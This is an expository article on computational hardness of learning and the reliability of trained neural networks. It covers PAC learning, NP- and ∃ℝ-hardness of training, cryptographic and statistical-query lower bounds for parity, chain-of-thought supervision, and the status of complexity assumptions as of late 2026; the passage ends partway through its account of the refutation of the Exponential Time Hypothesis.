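# Computational hardness and the reliability of trained neural networks

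## What it means for a network to be reliable and for learning to be hard

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixels of a photograph or an encoded sentence, and passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple transformations to produce an answer. A training program works out the weights from examples, so nobody sets them by hand. Systems that read X-rays, write software and hold conversations are trained in much the same way.

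Computer scientists have also known since the 1980s that learning from examples has limits. With the right weights, a network of modest size could compute some functions perfectly, but if certain widely held mathematical assumptions are true, no efficient method can find those weights or anything else that works as well. This raises the question of whether every trained network must fail somewhere. The answer depends on what "hard" and "fail" mean, and both words have several technical senses that are easy to confuse.

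### Training lowers an average

Training usually starts from random weights. The program runs the network on labelled examples and averages how far its answers are from the labels. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that average, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The average error can become very small even if the network gets one kind of input wrong every time.

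Suppose a bank uses a network to read the amounts on handwritten cheques. On one cheque in 10,000, the writer has crossed out the amount and corrected it, and the network reads every ordinary cheque correctly and every corrected one incorrectly. Its average accuracy is 99.99%, but a customer with a corrected cheque is certain to have it misread. The bank may well not notice the problem beforehand, because a random test sample of 1,000 cheques has about a 90% chance of containing no corrected ones, and the network would then score 100%. Training also provides little pressure to fix the problem, since even a perfect fix would lower the average error by only 0.01 percentage points. If the system processes a million cheques a day, it misreads about 100 of them.

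### Probably approximately correct

The standard mathematical model of learning from examples has the same tolerance built in. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, and it now goes by the name of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. There is an unknown rule $f$ that gives each input $x$ a label, and an unknown source $D$ of random inputs. The learner receives inputs from $D$ with their correct labels and must return a predictor $h$. The error parameter $\varepsilon$ caps the probability that $h$ gets a fresh input from the same source wrong:

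$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\le \varepsilon.$$

Because the drawn examples may be unrepresentative, $h$ only has to meet the error cap $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the confidence parameter. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if it meets this requirement for every rule in the class, every source $D$, and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between zero and one.

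Why not ask for zero error? Because, as Servedio notes, ruling out very rare "corner cases" may take exhaustive exposure to every possible input. A simple case gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a lender approves applicants by a plain conjunction of conditions drawn from 20 yes-or-no facts (employed, and not bankrupt, and so on). The learner begins with a rule that demands every fact and also its opposite, then strikes out each demand that some approved applicant failed to meet. A sample of

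$$m=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

applicants is enough, where $N$ is the number of candidate rules. Here $N$ is $3^{20}$, since the rule can require each fact, forbid it or ignore it. For an error of at most 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, that comes to about 266,000 applicants, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero the number grows without limit. Even with 266,000, the guarantee leaves open that all the remaining errors fall on one kind of applicant. It also lapses if applicants start to come from a different source.

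### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and conditional results

The lender's rule can be learned, and learning it is quick. Theorists count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. At size 100, an algorithm with cubic growth takes a million steps, while one that tries all $2^{100}$ combinations takes about $10^{30}$. A problem is computationally hard if no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

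Proofs of hardness usually show that one problem is at least as hard as others. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Most experts expect that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

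Servedio gives an example of how this applies to learning. Graph colouring asks whether a set of dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour, and it is NP-complete. The drawing can be turned into training data for a rule that has three terms, each a conjunction, and accepts any input that satisfies at least one of them. Each dot becomes a string of ones with a single zero at that dot's position, which the rule must accept. Each line becomes a string of ones with zeros at the positions of its two ends, which the rule must reject. Suppose some rule of this form labels every example correctly, and each dot is coloured according to a term that its example satisfies. If two joined dots satisfied the same term, that term could not require a one at either dot's position, nor a zero anywhere, so it would also accept the line's example, which the rule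 must reject. Hence the rule yields a valid colouring, and a valid colouring yields a rule in much the same way. A fast learner that always returned three-term rules would therefore solve graph colouring fast.

That learner is *proper*, meaning that its output must have the same form as the rule that produced the data. An *improper* learner may return any predictor that runs quickly, and for three-term rules this freedom removes the difficulty. Any such rule can be rewritten as a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, one from each term. With 20 input bits there are at most 64,000 such conditions, so the learner can start with all of them and strike out each one that an accepted example violates. This learner needs more data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out, because it chooses from a much larger set of rules. A hardness proof that covers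 only proper learning therefore leaves open whether good prediction is hard.

The colouring argument is also a *conditional result*, a theorem that holds only if some unproved assumption is true. Learning theory cannot avoid such results because, as Servedio observes, if P equalled NP, an efficient learner would exist for every class of functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. These assumptions sometimes turn out to be false. Many lower bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, until Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm and a computer-checked proof. Even so, a refutation can have no practical effect. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in the same month, but Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive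 search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

### Five problems that share the word "hard"

*Fitting*, the narrowest of them, is the task of finding weights with which a network of fixed shape gets every example on a fixed list right. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which fires when a weighted sum passes a threshold. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) rightly treats this as a worst-case result, which does not make every training run in practice hard. The result also concerns one prescribed shape, and a larger network may fit the same list easily.

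*Learning to predict* requires good answers on new inputs, but not a network of a prescribed shape. Hardness here means that improper learning fails too, which is a far stronger claim. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) reports no success in proving this from NP-hardness, so theorists turn to other assumptions, often from cryptography. Anyone who holds a public encryption key can make unlimited examples of encrypted messages paired with their originals, so an efficient learner of the decryption rule would break the cipher. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) recounts that improper learning is hard even for networks of depth two under various complexity assumptions. One caveat from Zhao, important for trained networks, is that the hard inputs in the cryptographic proof are encrypted random messages, which are nothing like natural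 images or language.

A predictor may do well on average and still change its answer when someone alters the input very slightly. *Learning to predict robustly* means keeping low the probability that some small permitted change to an input causes an error. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task in which ordinary prediction is easy and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm that uses only noisy averages over the data can find one.

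It can also be hard to compute a network that is known to exist, because an existence proof need not give a method for constructing it. According to *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021), accurate and stable networks provably exist for many simple classification problems, but training with a fixed architecture yields networks that are either inaccurate or unstable. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on producing medical images from scanner data, describes a proof by Antun, Colbrook and Hansen that no algorithm can compute certain good networks in a general setting, however long it runs, although one can under extra conditions.

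*Checking* a trained network means deciding, with its weights fixed, whether every input in some range gets an acceptable output. For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, this is co-NP-complete. If the network is faulty, a single bad input proves it, but if the network is sound, no short proof is known that would always show it. Training a ReLU network belongs to a different class, defined by systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, attributes the difference to which quantities are unknown. Checking multiplies unknown inputs by known weights, which keeps the algebra linear within each unit, whereas training involves unknown weights that multiply one another's effects from layer to layer. A better method for checking networks therefore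 does not guarantee a better method for training them, or the reverse.

### Too little data is a different limit

All five problems concern computation, but a learner can also fail because its examples do not contain enough information. Either limit can occur without the other. Consider every rule that can be written as a circuit in 10,000 bits. By the formula above, about 694,000 examples, a modest amount of data, are enough to learn any of these rules to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. But the obvious method searches through up to $2^{10{,}000}$ circuits, and theorists believe that for some classes of rules no method is much faster. Conversely, if a bank's training set contains no corrected cheques, and nothing in the ordinary ones indicates how to read a correction, the learner cannot work out how to read one, however much computing it does.

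Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why small changes to an input so easily fool known classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The list is also useful for other kinds of failure, because a network's failure does not by itself show that computational hardness is the cause. The training data may simply have lacked some examples.

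### Reliability, instability and residual risk

*Reliability* is how dependably a system behaves as required across the situations it meets. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, uses a definition from international standards that specifies a given period of time and "under given conditions". The conditions matter because the same cheque reader can be reliable for a bank that refuses corrected cheques and unreliable for one that accepts them. *Perfect reliability* means no failure on any permitted input, which no PAC guarantee with $\varepsilon$ above zero can ensure.

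Reliability also involves more than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the sense of limited harm. The paper scores consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. For example, one system might succeed in nine of ten runs on every task, while another always succeeds on nine of ten tasks and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 0.64 for consistency and the second scores 1. Users of the second system can learn to avoid giving it the tenth task.

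*Instability* is an observed change in a network's behaviour after a change that should not matter, such as rerunning the same task or asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Instability and hardness can occur separately, although it is easy to mistake the first for the second. A network may be unstable on a task that is easy to learn, and the imaginary cheque reader may misread a corrected amount the same way every time.

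The public and regulators usually care ultimately about *residual risk*, the probability and severity of the undesired behaviour that remains after all safeguards are in place. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) also treats risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude, and warns that trying to eliminate it entirely can be counterproductive because some failures will always remain. Suppose the bank compares each reading with the amount in words and catches 99 of every 100 misreadings. The network is as bad at corrected cheques as before, but undetected errors drop from about 100 a day to one. Whether one undetected error a day is acceptable depends on the size of the error. For AI systems that act on their own, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a pattern in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, so assessing their risk requires examining the worst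 failures even when the failure rate is low.

The evidence on these questions comes from proofs, experiments and measurements in use. A proof can establish limits on what any efficient method, or any method at all, can achieve in the worst case, provided that its assumptions hold. An experiment can show how often particular networks fail under particular changes, but not that every network must fail. Measurements in use can estimate, or at least bound, how often a system fails on the inputs it actually receives, as long as those inputs stay much the same.

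## Proofs that some functions cannot be learned efficiently

The earliest hardness proofs about neural networks concern fitting a network to training data, and they limit prediction very little. Proofs from cryptography do limit prediction, and using a larger network does not avoid those limits.

### Fitting a fixed network to a fixed list

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that training a network with two hidden units is NP-complete by showing that a fast training method for it would also solve set splitting, another NP-complete problem. In set splitting, one is given some items and a list of groups of those items, and must decide whether the items can be divided between two boxes so that no group is entirely in one box.

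To turn this into training data, give each item its own input position. The input with a one only at that position is a negative example. For each group, the input with ones at all its members' positions is a positive example. The input of all zeros is also positive. Each hidden unit draws a flat boundary through the space of inputs. Suppose the output unit accepts an input only if both hidden units do. Every negative example must then lie beyond at least one boundary, and no positive example may lie beyond either. Put an item in box 1 if its example lies beyond the first boundary, and in box 2 otherwise. If a whole group were in box 1, each member's weighted sum would fall short of the first unit's threshold. The weighted sum for the group's example is the total of its members' sums, so it would fall short too, and the network would reject an input that it has to accept. A perfect fit therefore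 gives a valid split. Blum and Rivest also turn any valid split into weights, and they add six more examples to stop the output unit from combining the hidden units in any other way.

The proof depends on the network having only two boundaries. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network or input encoding might make the same data easy to fit, and they gave an example. Training is again NP-complete (with three-valued inputs) if the output unit accepts when exactly one hidden unit fires. But a single threshold unit that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit all the same data, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. With 50 inputs, this unit has about 1,300 weights.

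Later work placed training in a class that is probably harder than NP. The *existential theory of the reals* (∃ℝ) contains every problem that reduces to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Zhang proved in 1992 that training is complete for this class if the problem may prescribe some of the weights. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) removed that condition but used wiring chosen to be difficult. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) then proved completeness for an ordinary network with two inputs, one fully connected layer of ReLU units and two outputs. With one output instead of two, the problem is in NP.

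Bertschinger and colleagues show that, for any algebraic number, some list of rational data points can be fitted perfectly, but only with weights that involve that number. If the number is $\sqrt2$, for example, no rounded weights can fit the data perfectly. This suggests that the theorem is far from practice, where weights have 32 bits or fewer and nobody needs a perfect fit. Abrahamsen and colleagues did not know whether coming close to the best possible error is also hard, and they call their result an "indication" of practical difficulty.

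The problem disappears for large enough networks. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that once the hidden units outnumber the examples, some setting of the weights fits any list of examples that does not contradict itself. They know of no direct implication from the hardness of fitting to the hardness of learning, and the two can differ even for a single ReLU unit. Fitting one as well as possible to an arbitrary list of labels is NP-hard. But Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) recall in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that if a ReLU unit produced the labels, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn it for any distribution of inputs.

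### A learner that would break a cipher

A proof that a function is hard to predict must rule out every predictor, whatever its size or form. Servedio traces such proofs to Valiant's 1984 paper. The standard argument starts from a *pseudorandom function*, which is a family of functions with one member for each secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but without the key, no efficient program can tell its outputs from coin flips, even if the program chooses the inputs. Cryptographers design ciphers such as AES to behave this way. In one example, the key and the input are each 128 bits long, and the label is the first bit of the encrypted input.

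With the key fixed, encryption is a fixed sequence of elementary logic operations, so a circuit of modest size computes the label. A network can imitate that circuit gate by gate. If $a$ and $b$ are bits, then $1-a$ is NOT $a$, and

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

equals 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is AND. These two gates are enough to build any circuit. A network of about the same size as the circuit therefore computes the label perfectly on every input, with the key built into its weights. The same construction works for anything a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

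Suppose that some efficient training method could learn these functions from random examples to, for example, 90% accuracy. A codebreaker has a sealed box that contains either the cipher with an unknown key or a source of coin flips that gives the same answer whenever an input is repeated. The codebreaker feeds the box random inputs, trains a predictor on the labelled results, and tests it on 1,000 fresh inputs. If the box contains the cipher, the predictor gets about 900 right. If it contains coin flips, the fresh labels are independent of the earlier ones, so any predictor gets about 500 right, and the chance of 600 or more is below one in a billion. The codebreaker can therefore tell the cipher from coin flips efficiently. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules this out, so no such training method exists.

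The codebreaker uses only the predictor's answers, so the argument covers improper learning. It also covers every training method that runs in polynomial time. Even 65% accuracy would be enough to break the cipher. The result applies to the whole family of functions rather than to any single one, because for any single key there is a trivial "learner" that has the key written into it and ignores the data. No single efficient method can work for a typical unknown key.

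The conclusion is conditional, because nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. They exist if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) equates that assumption with "the existence of cryptography itself". One-way functions could exist even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

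### Why gradients reveal almost nothing about a parity

Parity gives a simpler example, and for training methods that rely on averages it needs no unproved assumption. Suppose each input $x$ consists of $n$ random bits and $S$ is a hidden subset of the positions. The label is $+1$ if the number of ones in those positions is even and $-1$ if it is odd:

$$\chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i}.$$

A network with one modest hidden layer can compute this for any $S$. Training has to identify which of the $2^n$ subsets is $S$.

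Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of any network with weights $w$, and let $F_S(w)$ be the average of $\tfrac12(p_w(x)-\chi_S(x))^2$ over all inputs. Gradient descent uses the slope of this average in each weight $w_j$, which is

$$\frac{\partial F_S}{\partial w_j}=\mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,g_j(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g_j(x)\big],\qquad g_j(x)=\frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w_j}.$$

Only the second term, the correlation between the target and the network's derivative, depends on the hidden subset $S$.

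Two different parities always have zero correlation with each other. Some position belongs to one subset and not the other, and since that bit is as often 0 as 1, the product of the two parities averages to zero. The $2^n$ parities therefore behave like $2^n$ perpendicular axes, and $g_j$ is a vector in that space. Its squared length is the sum of its squared components along the axes. This is Parseval's identity, a many-dimensional version of Pythagoras' theorem:

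$$\sum_{S}\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S\,g_j\big]^2=\mathbb{E}\big[g_j^2\big].$$

There are $2^n$ terms on the left. If $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$ is at most 1, the squared correlation averages at most $1/2^n$ over all hidden subsets.

For $n=50$ this is about $9\times10^{-16}$, so a typical correlation is no larger than about $3\times10^{-8}$. A training program estimates the slope from a batch of examples, and with a million examples the sampling error is about $10^{-3}$, more than 30,000 times the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take around $10^{15}$ examples. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding a number near 1 causes an error of similar size to the signal. The network's depth, width and wiring affect the calculation only through the size of $g_j$. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved more generally that the whole gradient's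 variance across targets is at most its squared scale divided by the number of mutually uncorrelated targets.

To show that an entire training run fails, and not just that the signal is tiny at one setting of the weights, theorists use the *statistical query* (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced. Instead of receiving individual examples, an SQ algorithm can request the average of any bounded function of the input and label, and it gets the answer to within a tolerance $\tau$. By the Parseval calculation, at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets can have a correlation above $\tau$ with any one request, and all the others are compatible with the same answer. At $\tau=0.001$, each answer eliminates at most a million subsets out of $10^{15}$, so the algorithm needs about a billion answers. This is feasible, since a network with a million weights gets a million averages at every step. But the number of answers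 needed doubles with every extra bit, and at $n=100$ it is about $10^{24}$. As Servedio notes, SQ lower bounds such as this one hold unconditionally.

Experiments agreed with the theory. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on random parities, using a hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, which is more than enough to represent any such parity. The accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits, networks trained for a reasonable time did no better than guessing. They tested only one small architecture, so the trend matters more than the exact point of failure. The difficulty came from not knowing the subset. When the subset is all the bits, and so known beforehand, a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one bit at a time, can learn the task.

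The effect also occurs with inputs other than strings of bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Shamir for targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs. The gradient is nearly the same whatever the hidden weights are, once the number of inputs and the frequency of the wave are moderately large.

### Two ways round the parity result

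Parity is easy for an algorithm that looks at examples one by one. Write $s_i=1$ if position $i$ belongs to the hidden subset and $s_i=0$ if not. Each example then gives one linear equation in the unknowns $s_i$,

$$s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_nx_n\equiv y \pmod 2,$$

where $y$ is 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one unknown at a time, solves the system. For $n=50$, 60 random examples determine the subset with a probability of about 99.9%, and the solution takes a computer a fraction of a second.

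This method fails if some of the labels are wrong, because a single false equation can make the solution wrong. With 1,000 bits and one label in ten flipped at random, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about $10^{-46}$. Servedio describes a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm learns parity from noisy labels. The fastest known method takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. Learning with Errors, the lattice problem behind much of modern cryptography, is a similar problem that uses larger numbers in place of bits.

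Gradient descent can also get round the SQ limit if its batches are small enough and its gradients precise enough. In practice, training programs average over a batch of examples, not over the whole source, and the gradient from a single example can reveal that example's input and label. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) therefore cautions that the 2017 theorem does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, which uses small random batches, cannot learn parity. Abbe and colleagues showed how the power of stochastic gradient descent depends on the batch size $b$ and the precision $\rho$ to which the program computes gradients. If $b\rho<1/8$, it can imitate any learning algorithm that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, it can do no more than an SQ algorithm.

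With gradients accurate to about one part in 1,000, the method has full power for batches of up to about 127 examples. It is certain to lose that power only when batches are much larger than four million (for $n=50$). Many real training runs would fall below or between these limits, so the SQ bound does not strictly apply to them. However, the proof of full power uses a network whose wiring and starting weights are designed to make gradient updates carry out the steps of some other algorithm. The proof is no reason to expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to discover Gaussian elimination. For ordinary networks, the evidence of hardness is still the near-constant gradient and the failed experiments.

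The argument from ciphers still holds in both cases, because it rules out every polynomial-time method, and Gaussian elimination and stochastic gradient descent both run in polynomial time.

### Random weights, Gaussian inputs and a little noise

One could object that ciphers are artificial. In the PAC model, an adversary chooses both the target network and the source of inputs, but nobody designs real tasks to be unlearnable. Theorists have therefore studied settings in which the adversary makes fewer of these choices.

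In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, Daniely and Vardi study a two-layer target network with only about $\log^2 n$ hidden units, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random from a normal or uniform distribution. An adversary sees the weights and can then choose only the source of inputs. Daniely and Vardi assume that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell random K-SAT formulas, which are long lists of random logical conditions, from ones that have a solution. Under this assumption, they show that no efficient algorithm learns most of these networks for every source of inputs. The success of training therefore can't be explained by a general property of weights that, say, nine in ten random networks share, because most random networks would then be easy to learn.

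Later work restricted the inputs as well. Efficient algorithms can learn two-layer networks when the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution and the adversary's weights are given a little random noise. Adding this noise, known as *smoothing*, removes finely tuned coincidences. Daniely and colleagues proved that, given a cryptographic assumption, this success does not extend to deeper networks.

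| Layers in the target | Its weights | Inputs | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adversary's choice | Adversary's choice | Hard |
| 2 | Random | Adversary's choice | Hard |
| 2 | Adversary's choice plus noise | Gaussian | Efficient algorithm exists |
| 2 | Adversary's choice plus noise | Random bits, mostly ones, plus noise | Hard |
| 3 | Adversary's choice plus noise | Gaussian | Hard |

The proof for three layers uses a generator that Goldreich proposed. The generator has a secret string of $n$ bits and a public list of small random groups of positions in that string. For each group, it applies a fixed rule to the secret bits at those positions and outputs one bit. The proof assumes that no efficient program can reliably tell these outputs from coin flips, even when there are far more outputs than secret bits. A three-layer network with the secret in its weights can compute the output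 for any group. As with the cipher, the codebreaker trains a predictor on some of the bits, tests it on $n^3$ others, and concludes that the bits came from the generator if the squared error is at most $2/n$.

The noise makes it hard for the codebreaker to label examples as the noisy network would, because the codebreaker doesn't know the secret weights. Daniely and colleagues dealt with this by leaving a wide margin. At the units that matter, the total input is at most $-1$ or at least 2, and the noise moves it by no more than one half. The units that should be inactive therefore stay inactive, and the labels do not depend on the unknown weights.

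This theorem shows that learning can be hard even without finely tuned weights or contrived inputs. It does not show that typical real tasks are hard, because the noise in the theorem is small and shrinks as the network grows, and Gaussian inputs are very different from photographs or sentences.

### Labels for the intermediate steps

Changing the training data can make more difference than changing the target. In the 50-bit parity problem above, each example could also record a running total, which gives the parity of the hidden positions among the first bit, the first two bits, and so on up to all 50. When bit $i$ is 1, the total changes at step $i$ if position $i$ is in the hidden subset and stays the same otherwise, so one example with a 1 in a given position shows whether that position is in the subset. Twenty random examples settle all 50 positions with a probability above 99.99%. Each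 step is also easy for gradient descent to learn, since it depends on only two bits.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already seen this effect in 2017. Each input was a set of $k$ small images of a sloping line, and the label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped one way. Networks trained only on this label learned more slowly as $k$ grew, and when $k$ was large enough they made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks also trained on the direction of each line did far better with 2,500 steps.

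Language models get similar help from worked solutions, which researchers call *chain-of-thought* supervision. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, studied an extreme case, a single neuron that runs repeatedly and adds each output to its input. They proved that it can reproduce any circuit of $s$ gates in about $s^2$ steps, and hence anything a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Learning is efficient if the training data contain every intermediate output, because each step is then an example of what the neuron should do, and linear programming can find suitable weights. Learning is hard if the data contain only final answers, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Magen and colleagues also trained one such neuron on the internal activity of an image classifier, and it agreed with the classifier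 on about 99% of test images.

However, the worked steps have to be consistent. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) considered two sources of worked solutions that always reach the same correct answer by different steps. Each source supplies solutions for a different part of the inputs. Every example is labeled with its source, and a learner can master either source's method from that source's examples. But if it is hard to predict which source covers a new input, learning the shared answer can be as hard as breaking a cipher. The learner can still produce one candidate answer per source, and one of the two will usually be right. Learning becomes efficient again if the learner can choose which inputs to send to each source. The number of solutions it needs from each source then does not depend on how small the final error has to be.

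The argument from ciphers still holds. The steps of an encryption would reveal the key, much as the running totals reveal the subset, so whoever supplies them must already know the secret. Worked solutions help with tasks that people or other programs can already do step by step, but they are not available for a rule that nobody knows.

### Why training succeeds so often

Hardness theorems are logically consistent with networks learning a vast range of useful tasks, though many people see this success as evidence that the theorems must be wrong or irrelevant. When a class of functions is provably hard to learn, every efficient method fails on some members of the class, but the same method can still succeed on all the members that anyone cares about. The success of networks raises the question of how useful tasks differ from parities and ciphers.

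One popular explanation of successful training concerns the *loss landscape*, the surface that shows the average error for every setting of the weights. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it could get stuck in a bad local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest on the surface. Researchers have proved that some simplified networks have no bad local minima. One might guess that useful tasks have landscapes without them and that hard tasks have landscapes full of them.

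Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, found a model for which this guess is false. A *tree tensor network* combines its inputs in stages along the branches of a tree, and each stage is linear in each of its inputs separately, as the product $xy$ is. It can represent any logical formula that uses each variable once, including every parity, so the SQ bound applies to it as it does to neural networks. But Furman and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that, for every target the model can represent, each local minimum is a global minimum if its weights are the smallest that give the same outputs. If the weights meet this condition when training starts, idealised gradient descent preserves it. Even without the condition, every imperfect setting of the weights is connected to one with lower error by a path along which the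 error never rises.

Training on parity may be slow in this model because the error surface is flat in places. Furman and colleagues examined a setting of the parameters at which the network gives both answers a weight of one half on every input. This setting is a saddle point, meaning that the slope is zero although some directions lead downhill. Near it, a move of distance $r$ can lower the error by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the error by at most about $10^{-33}$ times that constant, which gradient descent can hardly detect.

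The result holds for squared error and for targets that the model can represent exactly, and bad local minima can appear if these conditions are relaxed. Furman and colleagues did not prove that training on parity passes near this saddle, and they only conjecture that other hard targets produce similar saddles. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that the absence of bad local minima cannot by itself explain why useful tasks are learnable.

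A more promising idea is that in useful tasks, partial results already help predict the answer. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that, for some input distributions, training one layer at a time succeeds on functions that no shallow network can express efficiently. Furman and colleagues identify *local correlation* as what separates these functions from parity. It requires the intermediate results of the computation to be correlated with the final answer. Parity lacks this property, since knowing the parity of all but one of the hidden bits does not help predict the label. In a photograph, however, a patch of fur makes "dog" more likely even before a network has detected anything else.

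This seems plausible for images and language, but nobody has proved it. The theorems cover particular families of logical formulas, and their conditions depend on the correct circuit, which is unknown for recognising a dog or answering a question. Most of a task may also give partial credit while some part of it does not. The usual way to find out whether a network can learn a new task is still to train one and see.

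## What the hardness proofs assume, and which assumptions still stand

The statistical query bound for parity needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only learners that use only averages over the data. Almost every limit that applies to all kinds of learners depends on an unproved claim that some problem is hard. In October 2026 one of these claims, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false.

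| Assumption | A learning result that depends on it | Learners it covers | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Learning parity takes exponentially many averages | SQ algorithms | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | Fitting a network with two hidden units is hard | Those that must return such a network | Open, widely believed |
| One-way functions exist | Predicting a cipher under an unknown key is hard | All efficient learners | Open, widely believed |
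| Local pseudorandom generators exist | Learning three-layer networks with slightly noisy weights is hard | All efficient learners | Open |
| Learning with Errors (LWE) is hard | Learning rules that depend on a few of many inputs is hard | All efficient learners | Open, but a related problem has weakened |
| Randomised ETH | Learning formulas without NOT is hard | Those that return circuits without NOT | False |

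In a local pseudorandom generator, such as Goldreich's, each output bit depends on only a few bits of the secret. If such generators exist, or if LWE is hard, then one-way functions exist, and if one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse of any of these implications, so LWE could turn out to be easy even if one-way functions exist. If P = NP, every assumption in the table is false.

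### Why almost every proof needs an assumption

If P = NP, then every function that circuits of reasonable size can compute is efficiently learnable. An assumption-free proof that some class of these functions cannot be learned efficiently would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including a neural network with any possible set of weights. He does not expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. SQ bounds avoid this obstacle by restricting the information the learner receives.

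Assuming only that P ≠ NP may not be enough to prove that learning is hard, because NP-hardness concerns the worst input, whereas a learner fails only if it errs on a sizeable share of random inputs. In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026) recall a 2008 theorem by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao. It shows that if the usual kinds of reduction could prove that learning general circuits is NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of classes built on top of NP, would collapse. Most theorists think it does not. More flexible reductions, which choose each question after seeing the previous answers, might still work. For now, it remains possible that NP-complete problems are hard in the worst case but easy on typical inputs. Impagliazzo called this possible world Heuristica, and ciphers would not be secure in it.

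### How the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables. Each condition names up to three variables or their opposites and requires at least one of them to hold. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about $2^n$ steps, and for decades better methods only reduced the constant that multiplies $n$ in the exponent. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed that this constant cannot be reduced below some $c>0$, so every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

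OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. An internal Anthropic model had found the core of another one on 16 October, with no human input. Both algorithms run in time

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

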